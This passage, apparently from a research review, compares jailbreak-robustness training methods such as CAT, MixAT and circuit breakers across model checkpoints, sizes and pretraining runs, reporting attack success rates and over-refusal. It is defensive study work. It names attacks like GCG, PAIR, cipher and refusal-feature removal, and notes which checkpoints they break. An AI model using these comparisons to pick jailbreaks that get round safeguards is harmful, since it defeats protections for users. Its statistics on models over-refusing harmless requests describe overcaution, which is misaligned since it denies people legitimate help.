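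It also can't be applied to Mistral. In the 2025 study with three checkpoints, the side effects were mainly on Mistral, whereas on WildChat they were mainly on Llama-3. Over-refusal rose by 24 points on Mistral, 5 on Llama-3 and less than 1 on Qwen. Part of the reason may be that Llama-3 already refused 40% of these prompts before training. On the hardest 1,000 or so OR-Bench prompts, training raised the refusal rate from 65% to 74% on Llama-3 and from 15% to 52% on Mistral.

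Training can reduce over-refusal on one checkpoint and increase it on another. *AnchorRep* (2026), which presents a defence that works on internal representations, reports refusal rates for 500 harmless but sensitive prompts.

| Checkpoint | Change in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −8.0 | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Phi-3 | −5.0 | 29.6% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3 | −4.4 | 39.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | +1.0 | 34.6% | 35.6% |
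| Vicuna | +12.8 | 23.6% | 36.4% |

The final rates for Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen are within about a point of each other. These rates alone don't show that the defence made Vicuna much more cautious and Llama-3 slightly less so.

The 2025 study combines safety and usefulness in a "trade-off score", a weighted average of ASR and over-refusal in which lower is better. With equal weights, circuit breakers improve the score from 29.8 to 23.4 on Mistral and from 27.0 to 26.4 on Llama-3. Based on the study's averages, circuit breakers score better than the untreated model only if ASR has more than about 39% of the weight on Mistral and 44% on Llama-3. The paper recommends giving safety 30% to 50% of the weight for products that put usefulness first, such as coding assistants, and 70% to 90% in fields such as healthcare. Circuit breakers would therefore improve the score for a hospital, but for a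 coding assistant the result depends on which weight the developer chooses within the recommended range.

### Choosing a model and judging a method

People who deploy models have good reason to prefer final ASR, because attackers face only the finished model. In Zou and colleagues' results, Llama-3 with circuit breakers is the safer choice at 3.8%, even though Mistral's ASR fell further. Final ASR is enough to compare the safety of finished models, provided over-refusal and general ability are reported too.

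Showing that one method is better than another requires comparing their gains on the same checkpoint. If two methods start from the same p₀, the one that reaches the lower p₁ also has the larger fall in points, the larger relative reduction and the larger change in log-odds. The four measures can therefore rank methods differently only when the methods start from different checkpoints or the results are averaged over several.

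Many deployers are in between, because they already have a model and want to know which method to apply to it. The final ASR of somebody else's model doesn't help them much. They need gains measured on a checkpoint like their own, and Qwen's result shows how badly a figure from Mistral could mislead them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, similarly distinguish claims about how safe a system is from claims about how well an attack method works. They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Their example of a failure is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

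Their main example of an incoherent comparison is on Llama 2 13B Chat, where one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack could succeed with any of 392 responses per request, while GCG had only one. The work is about attacks, but the same conditions apply to measuring a gain from training. An untreated model's ASR from a paper that allowed one response per request is not a valid baseline for a treated model tested with fifty.

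Judge errors can violate the second condition even when the judge has the same error rates on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured ASR is the true ASR times the judge's hit rate, plus the share of attacks that truly fail times its false-alarm rate. For example, a judge might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If training lowers the true ASR from 80% to 8% on one checkpoint and from 20% to 2% on another, both relative reductions are 90%. The measured reductions would be 84% and 70%, because false alarms make up a larger share of the measured ASR when the true ASR is low.

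The attack's settings also matter. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then asks a harmful question in that cipher. It reports the best version's success rate, the mean success rate over all versions, and union coverage, which is the share of requests for which at least one version succeeded.

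| | Best version | Mean of 36 versions | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The gap between these two untreated checkpoints is 64 points by the best version, 13 by the mean and 57 by union coverage. Maple and colleagues recommend union coverage to defenders because an attacker can try more than one version. They tested no robustness training, but the choice of measure affects any gain measured from such training. A method that blocked only the best version would look excellent on Mistral, but the remaining 35 versions would still break at least 19% of the requests.

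## Do rankings of methods hold across starting checkpoints?

A method that is much better than another on one starting checkpoint is usually better on others too, but methods of similar strength often change order. The evidence comes from the few studies with crossed designs, in which researchers apply every method to every checkpoint. The study with the most checkpoints, by Fu and Wang, compares two methods on six.

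### CAT and ER-CAT on six checkpoints

ER-CAT, described earlier, is Fu and Wang's variant of continuous adversarial training (CAT) that penalizes uneven singular values in the embedding matrix.

In their April 2026 study, they trained all six models with the same settings. Each run had 60 updates on batches of 8 harmful and 56 ordinary examples, with an attack radius of 0.05. Xhonneux and colleagues had instead adjusted CAT's settings for each model.

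Fu and Wang then ran their own reimplementations of six attacks. Four append a suffix to the request: GCG, BEAST, GCQ, and a method called AutoDAN that is different from the genetic algorithm of that name described earlier. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, which uses a fixed, human-written role-play prompt. Half of the 100 test requests came from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, another list of harmful instructions. Each model answered every jailbreak prompt five times, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these answers that the judge marked as harmful.

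The table shows the average ASR over the six attacks, as well as a win rate that measures usefulness. Another language model compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, and a win rate of 50% means equal quality. All figures are percentages.

| Starting checkpoint | ASR, untreated | ASR, CAT | ASR, ER-CAT | Win rate, untreated | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
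|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 77 | 37 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91 | 16 | 29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86 | 46 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91 | 77 | 74 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64 | 42 | 40 |

Fu and Wang list Llama-3-8B-Instruct among the models they trained but label it Llama-3.1-8B, a different release, in their results tables, so it is unclear which one they used.

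CAT has the lower average ASR on four of the six checkpoints, but the mean difference favours ER-CAT by 0.9 points because its advantages on the other two are larger. ER-CAT's average ASR is 6.7 points lower on Llama-2 and 3.5 points lower on Qwen, while CAT's advantage is never more than 3.3 points. The standard error of the mean difference is about 1.5 points, so the data are compatible with an advantage of almost 5 points for ER-CAT or almost 3 for CAT. Without Llama-2, the mean would favour CAT by 0.2 points. Across the 36 combinations of attack and checkpoint, ER-CAT has the lower ASR in 18 and CAT in 13, with five ties.

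CAT did best against all six attacks on Vicuna, but ER-CAT did best against all six on Llama-2, so testing only one of these models would not have shown that the ranking changes.

### Unequal costs behind similar success rates

CAT lowers Mistral's ASR to 4.9%, but it also lowers the model's win rate from 91% to 16%. Qwen's win rate also starts at 91% but falls only to 77%, with a higher final ASR of 12.5%. Llama-2 and Qwen have the highest ASRs after CAT, and they also kept the most usefulness. The same recipe evidently affected some checkpoints much more strongly than others, so ASR alone is a poor guide to which checkpoint suits CAT best.

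The win rates also make it harder to choose between the two methods. On Vicuna and Mistral, CAT is safer but ER-CAT is more useful. On Llama-2 and Qwen, ER-CAT is safer but CAT is slightly more useful. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, CAT is ahead on both measures, although its lead in ASR is less than half a point.

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and usefulness better. They base this on Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen, and the conclusion is reasonable for those four models, especially Vicuna, where ER-CAT's win rate is 28 points higher than CAT's and its ASR is 3.3 points higher. They do not discuss Llama-3.1's win rate, which is 16 points lower under ER-CAT than under CAT at nearly the same ASR.

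Even the best settings for a single method varied across checkpoints. Fu and Wang relaxed CAT's loss cut-offs because the original values damaged usefulness. This raised the win rate on four checkpoints, with the largest gain, 13 points, on Vicuna. It lowered the rate on Llama-3.1 from 52% to 46% and made no difference on Llama-2.

Other groups found that CAT reduced Mistral's usefulness much less. In Yu and colleagues' study, it lowered Mistral-Instruct v0.2's MT-Bench score only from 7.02 to 6.85. They used a different version of Mistral, a different measure of usefulness and different training settings, so the collapse in Fu and Wang's study doesn't show that CAT always has this effect on Mistral.

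### One training run per result

Fu and Wang do not report repeating any training run with a different random seed. The five answers per prompt average out randomness in how a model answers, but not in how it was trained.

Their own results suggest that the second kind is large. They trained Vicuna with ER-CAT six times, varying the weight of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0. From the lowest weight to the highest, GCG succeeded on 13.8%, 12.0%, 16.4%, 30.0%, 17.0% and 16.2% of attempts. The 30.0% came at a weight of 0.6, between 16.4% at 0.5 and 17.0% at 0.8. The penalty is unlikely to have such an abrupt effect, so noise probably explains much of the jump. For comparison, the gap between CAT and ER-CAT on Vicuna under GCG was 3.8 points.

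Fu and Wang also gave the loss on harmful examples a different weight in each method, 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight puts less pressure on the model to refuse, which could by itself explain why ER-CAT left Vicuna and Mistral more useful and slightly less safe. They report no CAT run at the lower weight, so this is untested. For ER-CAT on Qwen, they report that the BEAST attack succeeds 15.4% of the time in the main results but 10.4% in the test of penalty weights, at what should be the same setting. Using the lower figure would reduce Qwen's average from 9.0% to 8.1% and leave the order unchanged.

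The attack radius also affects the comparison. On Qwen, ER-CAT was more robust than CAT in most runs with a radius above 0.02. On Vicuna, the two methods stayed about equally robust as the radius grew, but CAT's usefulness fell quickly.

### CAT and CAPO on two small models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini with both CAT and CAPO. CAPO's training target depends on how strongly the starting checkpoint already prefers refusing. Apart from the MT-Bench scores, the table gives attack success rates in percent. The in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliance before the harmful request.

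| Starting checkpoint and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context attack | MT-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, untreated | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini, untreated | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 7.53 |

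Under GCG, CAT is stronger on Gemma and CAPO is stronger on Phi-3-mini. But the test used only 40 requests, so each is worth 2.5 points, and the gaps are five requests on Gemma and two on Phi-3-mini. Even if every request that broke the stronger model also broke the weaker one, chance would produce a gap of five requests about 6% of the time, as calculated earlier, and a gap of two half the time. The reversal under GCG is therefore weak evidence that the ranking depends on the starting checkpoint.

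The two methods differ more clearly on Phi-3-mini under the other attacks. PAIR succeeded on 16 of the 40 requests after CAT, the same number as before training, and on none after CAPO. The in-context attack succeeded on seven requests after CAPO and on none after CAT. CAPO was therefore clearly better against PAIR, and CAT against the in-context attack. On Gemma, PAIR succeeded on six requests after CAT and five after CAPO, and the in-context attack failed against both, so testing only Gemma would have missed the largest differences between the methods on Phi-3-mini.

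Phi-3-mini also answered more harmless requests after CAPO than after CAT, at 90% and 65% of the 40 harmless commands described earlier. Gemma answered all of them after either method. CAPO also trained for more passes through its data, 20 compared with five for CAT.

### CAT on two relatives of Mistral 7B

Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and Zephyr-7B-beta are both fine-tuned versions of the pretrained Mistral 7B. Before CAT, the PAIR attack broke them almost equally often, on 36 and 35 of the 40 requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that after CAT, PAIR still broke Mistral-Instruct on 31 requests but Zephyr on only four.

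Pretraining can't explain this gap, so it must come from the models' tuning before CAT, the CAT recipe or chance in the training runs. Xhonneux and colleagues used a 50% larger attack radius for Zephyr than for Mistral-Instruct. Zephyr's MT-Bench score also fell more, by 1.8 points compared with 0.9, and the training made it refuse far more exam questions. Zephyr therefore seems to have had stronger adversarial training. The two models were never trained with the same radius, so the contribution of their tuning before CAT is unknown.

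CAT's ranking against circuit breakers would depend on which model CAT started from. PAIR's attack success rate is 23.3% against the Mistral circuit-breaker model, compared with 10% against CAT on Zephyr and 77.5% against CAT on Mistral-Instruct v0.1.

### MixAT on four checkpoints

The strongest evidence that a ranking can carry over comes from a method called MixAT (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025). CAT shifts the embeddings of a plainly worded request, but many real attacks reword the request. MixAT therefore first rewrites some harmful requests using PAP, an attack based on 40 persuasion strategies, and then applies CAT's embedding attack to the rewritten text. By default, it applies the rewriting to half of the training batches.

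They trained MixAT and several rivals on Zephyr, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, then attacked each model with the same 40 HarmBench requests. Their main measure counts a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it, so the rate is much higher than an average over attacks. The table gives this rate in percent for the methods they ran on more than one checkpoint.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
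|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| LAT (the version labelled KL) | 97.5 | 67.5 | 75 | not run |
| PAP-AT (training on PAP rewrites only) | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| DualAT (PAP rewrites and embedding attacks, never combined) | 22.5 | 37.5 | not run | not run |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks added | 7.5 | 15 | 5 | not run |

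MixAT beats CAT, LAT and PAP-AT by more than 40 points on every checkpoint where they were compared. Dékány and colleagues made most of their design choices on Zephyr, so the other three checkpoints are a fairer test of the method, and its lead is about as large there. The text gives MixAT's rate on Zephyr as 12.5% rather than 15%, a difference of one request.

The ranking of CAT, LAT and PAP-AT changes with the starting checkpoint. CAT beats PAP-AT on Zephyr and Qwen2.5-32B and loses to it on the other two checkpoints. Only the difference on Qwen2.5-32B is clearly larger than chance would explain. There, at least one attack succeeded against the PAP-AT model on each of the 40 requests, while the CAT model withstood every attack on seven of them.

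The reversal between CAT and LAT is better supported. CAT leads by 12 requests on Zephyr, while LAT leads by six on Llama-3 and seven on Qwen2.5-14B. The choice of requests can't explain gaps this large, but differences in how the methods were trained still could. Dékány and colleagues found LAT hard to tune on Zephyr because usefulness fell quickly as robustness rose. They also tested a Llama-3 LAT model released by its developers. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against that model, compared with 67.5% against their own LAT model, and they could not reproduce the released model's performance with the public code. Two LAT runs from the same starting checkpoint therefore differed by 27.5 points, more than the 15 points between CAT and LAT on Llama-3 in the table.

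Random variation between training runs is another possible cause. Dékány and colleagues found that results vary least for very robust and very weak models and most for those in between. CAT, LAT and PAP-AT mostly fall in this middle range.

MixAT's robustness transfers better than its cost does. All four untreated models complied with about 99% of the harmless XSTest requests.

| Compliance with harmless XSTest requests, % | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
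|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 50.0 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 42.0 |
| PAP-AT | 94.0 | 84.4 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| MixAT | 74.0 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 47.2 |

On Zephyr, MixAT is more robust than CAT and much less prone to over-refusal. On Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, it refuses more harmless requests than CAT, and its MT-Bench score is about one point lower on the ten-point scale. MixAT's better trade-off is therefore clearest on Zephyr, the checkpoint its developers designed it on. On the others, developers have to weigh the extra robustness against the extra refusals.

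### R2D2 and CAT in the ReFAT study

Yu and colleagues retrained R2D2 and CAT alongside their own method, ReFAT, and plain refusal tuning. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR), in percent, across GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human jailbreaks. The average excludes the attack that removes the refusal feature, because ReFAT trains against that removal.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | Gemma 7B |
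|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 70.9 | 34.8 |
| Refusal tuning | 16.5 | 41.6 | 26.5 |
| R2D2 | 12.4 | 27.2 | not available |
| CAT | 9.2 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.8 | 18.4 | 9.2 |

The order is the same in all three columns, but R2D2 and CAT are practically tied on Mistral, and the averages hide reversals between them under three of the four attacks. Under PAIR, CAT is stronger on Llama-3 (16.1% against R2D2's 19.4%) and weaker on Mistral (45.7% against 39.5%). CAT is also stronger on Llama-3 and weaker on Mistral under AutoDAN, while the reverse is true under human jailbreaks. Under GCG, CAT leads on both checkpoints, even though R2D2 trains against GCG.

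The clearest reversal is under the attack missing from the table, which removes the model's refusal feature. Under this attack, CAT's ASR is 7 points lower than R2D2's on Llama-3 but 23 points higher on Mistral. Each figure comes from 400 requests, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain both gaps. Including this fifth attack in the average ASR would put R2D2 ahead of CAT on Mistral (30.7% against 35.1%) but leave CAT ahead on Llama-3. The two methods therefore rank the same on both checkpoints only if the average excludes this attack.

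### Counting agreements and reversals

These four studies contain 23 pairs of methods where the same group trained both methods on at least two of the same checkpoints. The count below compares each pair by the study's average ASR, except in the MixAT study, where it uses the share of requests that at least one attack broke. A pair counts as reversed if one method is ahead on some checkpoints and the other is ahead on the rest, however small the gaps.

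| Study | Checkpoints | Pairs of methods | Same order on all | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues (CAT, CAPO) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yu and colleagues (refusal tuning, R2D2, CAT, ReFAT) | 2 or 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dékány and colleagues (the six methods in the first MixAT table) | 2 to 4 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Fu and Wang (CAT, ER-CAT) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 23 | 18 | 5 |

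Rankings held for 18 of 23 pairs, but that probably overstates how stable they are. In 15 of those 18 pairs, at least one method was the study's own proposal or a variant of it. Researchers tune their own method with the most care, and a new method that loses on some checkpoints makes a weaker paper, so consistent wins are more likely to be published. Of the six pairs made up only of competing methods and baselines, three kept their order. Two of those three are comparisons with plain refusal tuning, which uses no attacks, and the third is the near-tie between R2D2 and CAT.

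The pairs also share training runs, so one unlucky run affects every pair that includes it. Five reversals in 23 pairs is therefore a rough description of four papers, not an estimate of how often rankings reverse in general. The circuit breaker loss with a redrawn random direction, discussed earlier, would add a sixth reversal because it did slightly better than the standard loss on Mistral but much worse on Llama-3.

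The number of reversals a study finds also depends on how many checkpoints it tests. Fu and Wang compared CAT with ER-CAT on six checkpoints, so that ranking had more chances to reverse than the ranking of R2D2 and CAT, which Yu and colleagues compared on two. A ranking that holds on two checkpoints might well reverse on a third.

### Trained and untreated models

The most reliable ranking places a model with robustness training above the same model without it. In Fu and Wang's results, the trained model has a lower attack success rate in 71 of 72 comparisons. The exception is CAT on Llama-2 under GCQ, where the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time after training and 5.6% before.

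Exceptions are more serious for some combinations of method and attack. CAT did nothing against PAIR on Phi-3-mini, as described above, or on Llama-3-8B in the study by Dékány and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests before training and 70% after. They argue that CAT struggles with reworded requests because it trains only on small shifts around the original wording, and these results fit that explanation. But CAT more than halved PAIR's success rate on many other checkpoints, so the weakness varies by checkpoint.

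PAP-AT varied the most across starting checkpoints. On Zephyr, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 15%. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell only from 97.5% to 92.5%, and AutoDAN succeeded more often after training (55%) than before (17.5%). The trained Qwen model still complied with 92% of the harmless XSTest requests, so the training may have changed it very little.

The effectiveness of defences that involve no training can also depend on the model. Niloy and Rahaman tried rewording each prompt before passing it to the model. This lowered ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, as much as their safety reminder did. On Mistral-7B, ASR was 50% without rewording and 60% with it, while the reminder lowered it to 10%. The exact figures are unreliable because the tests used only 20 prompts per model and a faulty judge, but the two defences look equally effective on Llama and very different on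 Mistral.

### One pair of models, two rankings

Two studies can also rank methods differently when they test the same models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests to the released R2D2 model and 10% of requests to Zephyr trained with CAT. Dékány and colleagues downloaded R2D2 and the released CAT version of Zephyr and found that PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests to R2D2 and 42.5% of requests to the CAT model. Both groups used 40 HarmBench requests.

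The 7.5% is unusually low, since three other groups had measured R2D2 under PAIR at close to 60%. PAIR was effective elsewhere in the MixAT study, where it broke untreated Zephyr on 97.5% of requests. The low figure may be due to R2D2's tendency to refuse commands but answer polite questions. If PAIR's helper model writes in commands, it would do badly against R2D2 and well against other models. Neither group tested this.

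In the MixAT study, the ranking also depended on the attack. R2D2 did better than the CAT model under PAIR and TAP (15% against 42.5% under TAP) but worse under PAP (65% against 40%). So when a ranking changes between two papers that use different checkpoints, the checkpoint is only one possible cause. Some of the change may come from how each group built its attacks, and separating the two effects requires running the same attacks on both checkpoints.

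## Do the size and the pretraining run of the starting model matter too?

Both seem to matter, but the evidence is indirect because almost none of the experiments used the robustness training methods compared so far. Model size affects how many examples and how much compute adversarial training needs. The pretraining run affects which jailbreaks work on a model and, by a few points, how often they work, even when the data and later tuning are the same.

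### Size without safety training

Mazeika and colleagues found similar attack success rates (ASR) across sizes within most model families. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of sizes. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ten models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters from Pythia, a research series trained on one public dataset.

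Most of their tasks are classification tasks. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on 20,000 labelled examples of one task, such as detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative, or judging which of two assistant replies is more harmless. They ran six such tasks on Pythia and four on Qwen2.5, with at least three random seeds for each classifier. GCG or another attack then added a few tokens to the input. The ASR here is the share of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

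Larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when models compared the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

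A seventh task does concern refusal. Howe and colleagues put harmful questions to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and ran GCG only on the questions that each model had refused without an attack. ASR fell steadily as model size increased. Larger models also refused more questions without an attack, with 98% refused at 14 billion parameters and 56% at 0.5 billion. They think the trend arises because larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. That is plausible, but Qwen's training procedure is only partly public, so models of different sizes may also have received different safety training.

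### Size and adversarial training

The same group then trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 examples using the current model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, so they made better use of each training example. They still needed more compute in total, because each round takes more compute on a larger model. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest Pythia models 60 rounds and the largest five.

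Larger models did better partly because they were more robust before robustness training. Models of all sizes improved at comparable rates, and a larger model that started out more robust stayed ahead, but the gap did not grow. The number of rounds needed to reach a fixed ASR therefore depends on the ASR before robustness training, as does the raw gain.

### Why a ranking at 2 billion parameters may not hold at 70 billion

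Howe and colleagues tested only adversarial training, so their results can't show whether the ranking of methods reverses between starting models, but they do suggest how it could.

The size of the starting model matters partly because a training step on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 35 times as much compute as one on a model with 2 billion, since the compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In an invented example, methods A and B both need 300 updates to take full effect, after which the ASR is 20% with A and 10% with B, but B's attacks make each update take ten times as much compute. If a lab has enough compute for 10,500 updates of A or 1,050 of B on the small model, both methods take full effect and B has the lower ASR. On the large model, the same compute is enough for 300 updates of A or 30 of B. A still takes full effect, but B gets only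 a tenth of the updates it needs, so A probably has the lower ASR.

Large models may need fewer updates, which would help B. But in the classifier experiments, the total compute needed for a given level of robustness still rose with model size, so fewer updates would not fully offset the extra compute. Real methods can differ in compute much more than those in the example, as R2D2 and CAT do.

The effect of model size may also depend on the attacks used in training. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers on random suffixes and then attacked them with GCG, ASR fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, but large models improved less. When they trained on GCG suffixes and the attacker moved the GCG string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. A researcher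 who tests only small models could therefore overrate a method that trains on weak attacks and underrate one that trains on strong attacks.

These inferences come from classifiers, whose accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or improved slightly after adversarial training. With chat models, however, the choice of method often depends on over-refusal and lost usefulness.

Direct evidence from chat models is scarce. Of the crossed studies in the previous section, only the MixAT study covers two sizes of the same model family, Qwen2.5. PAP-AT was slightly ahead of CAT at 14 billion parameters and well behind it at 32 billion, while MixAT beat both at each size. None of the crossed studies trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

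### Four generations of Gemma

A newer and larger model in the same series may also be easier to attack. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, compared one instruction-tuned model from each of the four generations of Google's Gemma. Mitra attacked each model with an evolutionary search that keeps the best attack for each combination of strategy, text encoding and type of harm, up to 288 attacks per run. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and not a refusal.

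| Generation | Parameters | ASR, evolved attacks (± standard deviation over three searches) | ASR, 400 plain requests | Answers to evolved attacks that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% | 33.9% |

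The last column holds the figures that the first version of the paper reported as ASR. Mitra corrected them because most of the extra answers were harmless.

Gemma 3 had a higher ASR than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every search. With three searches per model, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 0.10, so Mitra claims no statistical significance. The plain requests add some support, because Gemma 3's lead over Gemma 2 there is about three times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to the choice of 400 requests. The judge's labels are a weakness in the evidence, because a larger Llama model confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the judge had labelled harmful.

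Size and generation change together here, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. They do show that the name "Gemma" is a poor guide to how far a defence could lower ASR. The types of attack that succeed also differ between generations. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4, while misinformation attacks still succeeded 53% of the time against Gemma 4. A method that mainly improves refusals of cybercrime requests could therefore lower ASR substantially on Gemma 3 but barely change it on Gemma 4.

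Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and has the lowest ASR, so image input alone does not make a model unsafe. Changes in the training data or tuning recipe could explain Gemma 3's result equally well.

### 150 models with the same tuning

Each Pythia size and each Gemma generation is a single pretraining run. The random seeds in those two studies vary only the fine-tuning or the search for attacks, so some of the uneven trends could be chance differences between pretraining runs. Measuring such differences requires several pretraining runs on the same data, and developers rarely release more than one.

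Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used DataDecide, a public collection containing models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a choice of data sources and the rules for filtering and mixing them. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds, which set both the initial weights and the order of the data.

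Chang and colleagues tuned all 75 pretrained models with the published Tülu 3 procedure, which consists of supervised fine-tuning on conversations that include safety examples, followed by preference tuning. They tuned each model twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which gave 150 tuned models. They then sampled 20 answers from each tuned model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse.

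They compared models by correlating these rates prompt by prompt. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for the noise:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is how well its rates agree with the rates from a second set of its answers. For example, a measured correlation of 0.930 between two models that each have a reliability of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

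| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | Leads of 10–20 points between two jailbreak templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A prompt "reliably breaks" a model if at least nine in ten of the model's answers are not refusals. Most of the drop in each column comes from changing the pretraining run, and also changing the data recipe adds little to the drop. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 recipes.

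Any two models agree partly because of the prompts, since some jailbreak templates are strong against every model and some requests are easy to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed both effects from 1,212 prompts that combine 91 templates with 300 requests, the gap in agreement between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that share only a recipe rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The pretraining run therefore mainly affects which templates work with which requests.

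Pretraining again from the same seed also produces a different model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, which took about 745 GPU-hours each time. Parallel computation on GPUs is not exactly repeatable, and in a separate test, runs with the same seed had different weights after the first training step. After tuning, models from the three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the correlation for different seeds than to the correlation for a shared run. Publishing the seed is therefore not enough to let others recreate a starting checkpoint's weak points.

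The gap between shared and separate runs held up in several checks. It was 0.171 for the main data recipe at 1 billion parameters, 0.204 at 150 million and 0.211 at 300 million. With a different set of safety examples it was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same models on the original set. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, and pairs of models that shared a run agreed more than pairs that did not.

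### How often a model breaks

Correlation across prompts doesn't measure how often each model breaks overall, so two models can be weakest on the same prompts even if one refuses much more often.

The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance between models in average non-refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide (12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%, respectively), so the pretraining run could matter as much as the recipe. All three shares depend on which 25 recipes were available.

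Chang and colleagues then measured how often testing one model from each of two data recipes would rank the recipes wrongly. In 23.4% of comparisons, the two models came out in the opposite order from their recipes' six-model averages. A single model's rate has a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate for its recipe. The recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the noise from testing one model is about as large as the differences between recipes.

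A short calculation shows that these two numbers are enough to explain the reversals. If the recipe averages have a standard deviation s, each estimate has a standard error e, and both follow bell curves, then

share of reversals = arccos(s / √(s² + e²)) / π

With s = 3.5 and e = 3.44, this gives about 25%. Using three pretraining runs per recipe lowers the standard error to 3.44/√3 = 1.99 points, and the formula then gives about 16%. More post-training seeds on a single run would average out only the smallest of the three sources of variation.

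### What this means for a method tested on one checkpoint

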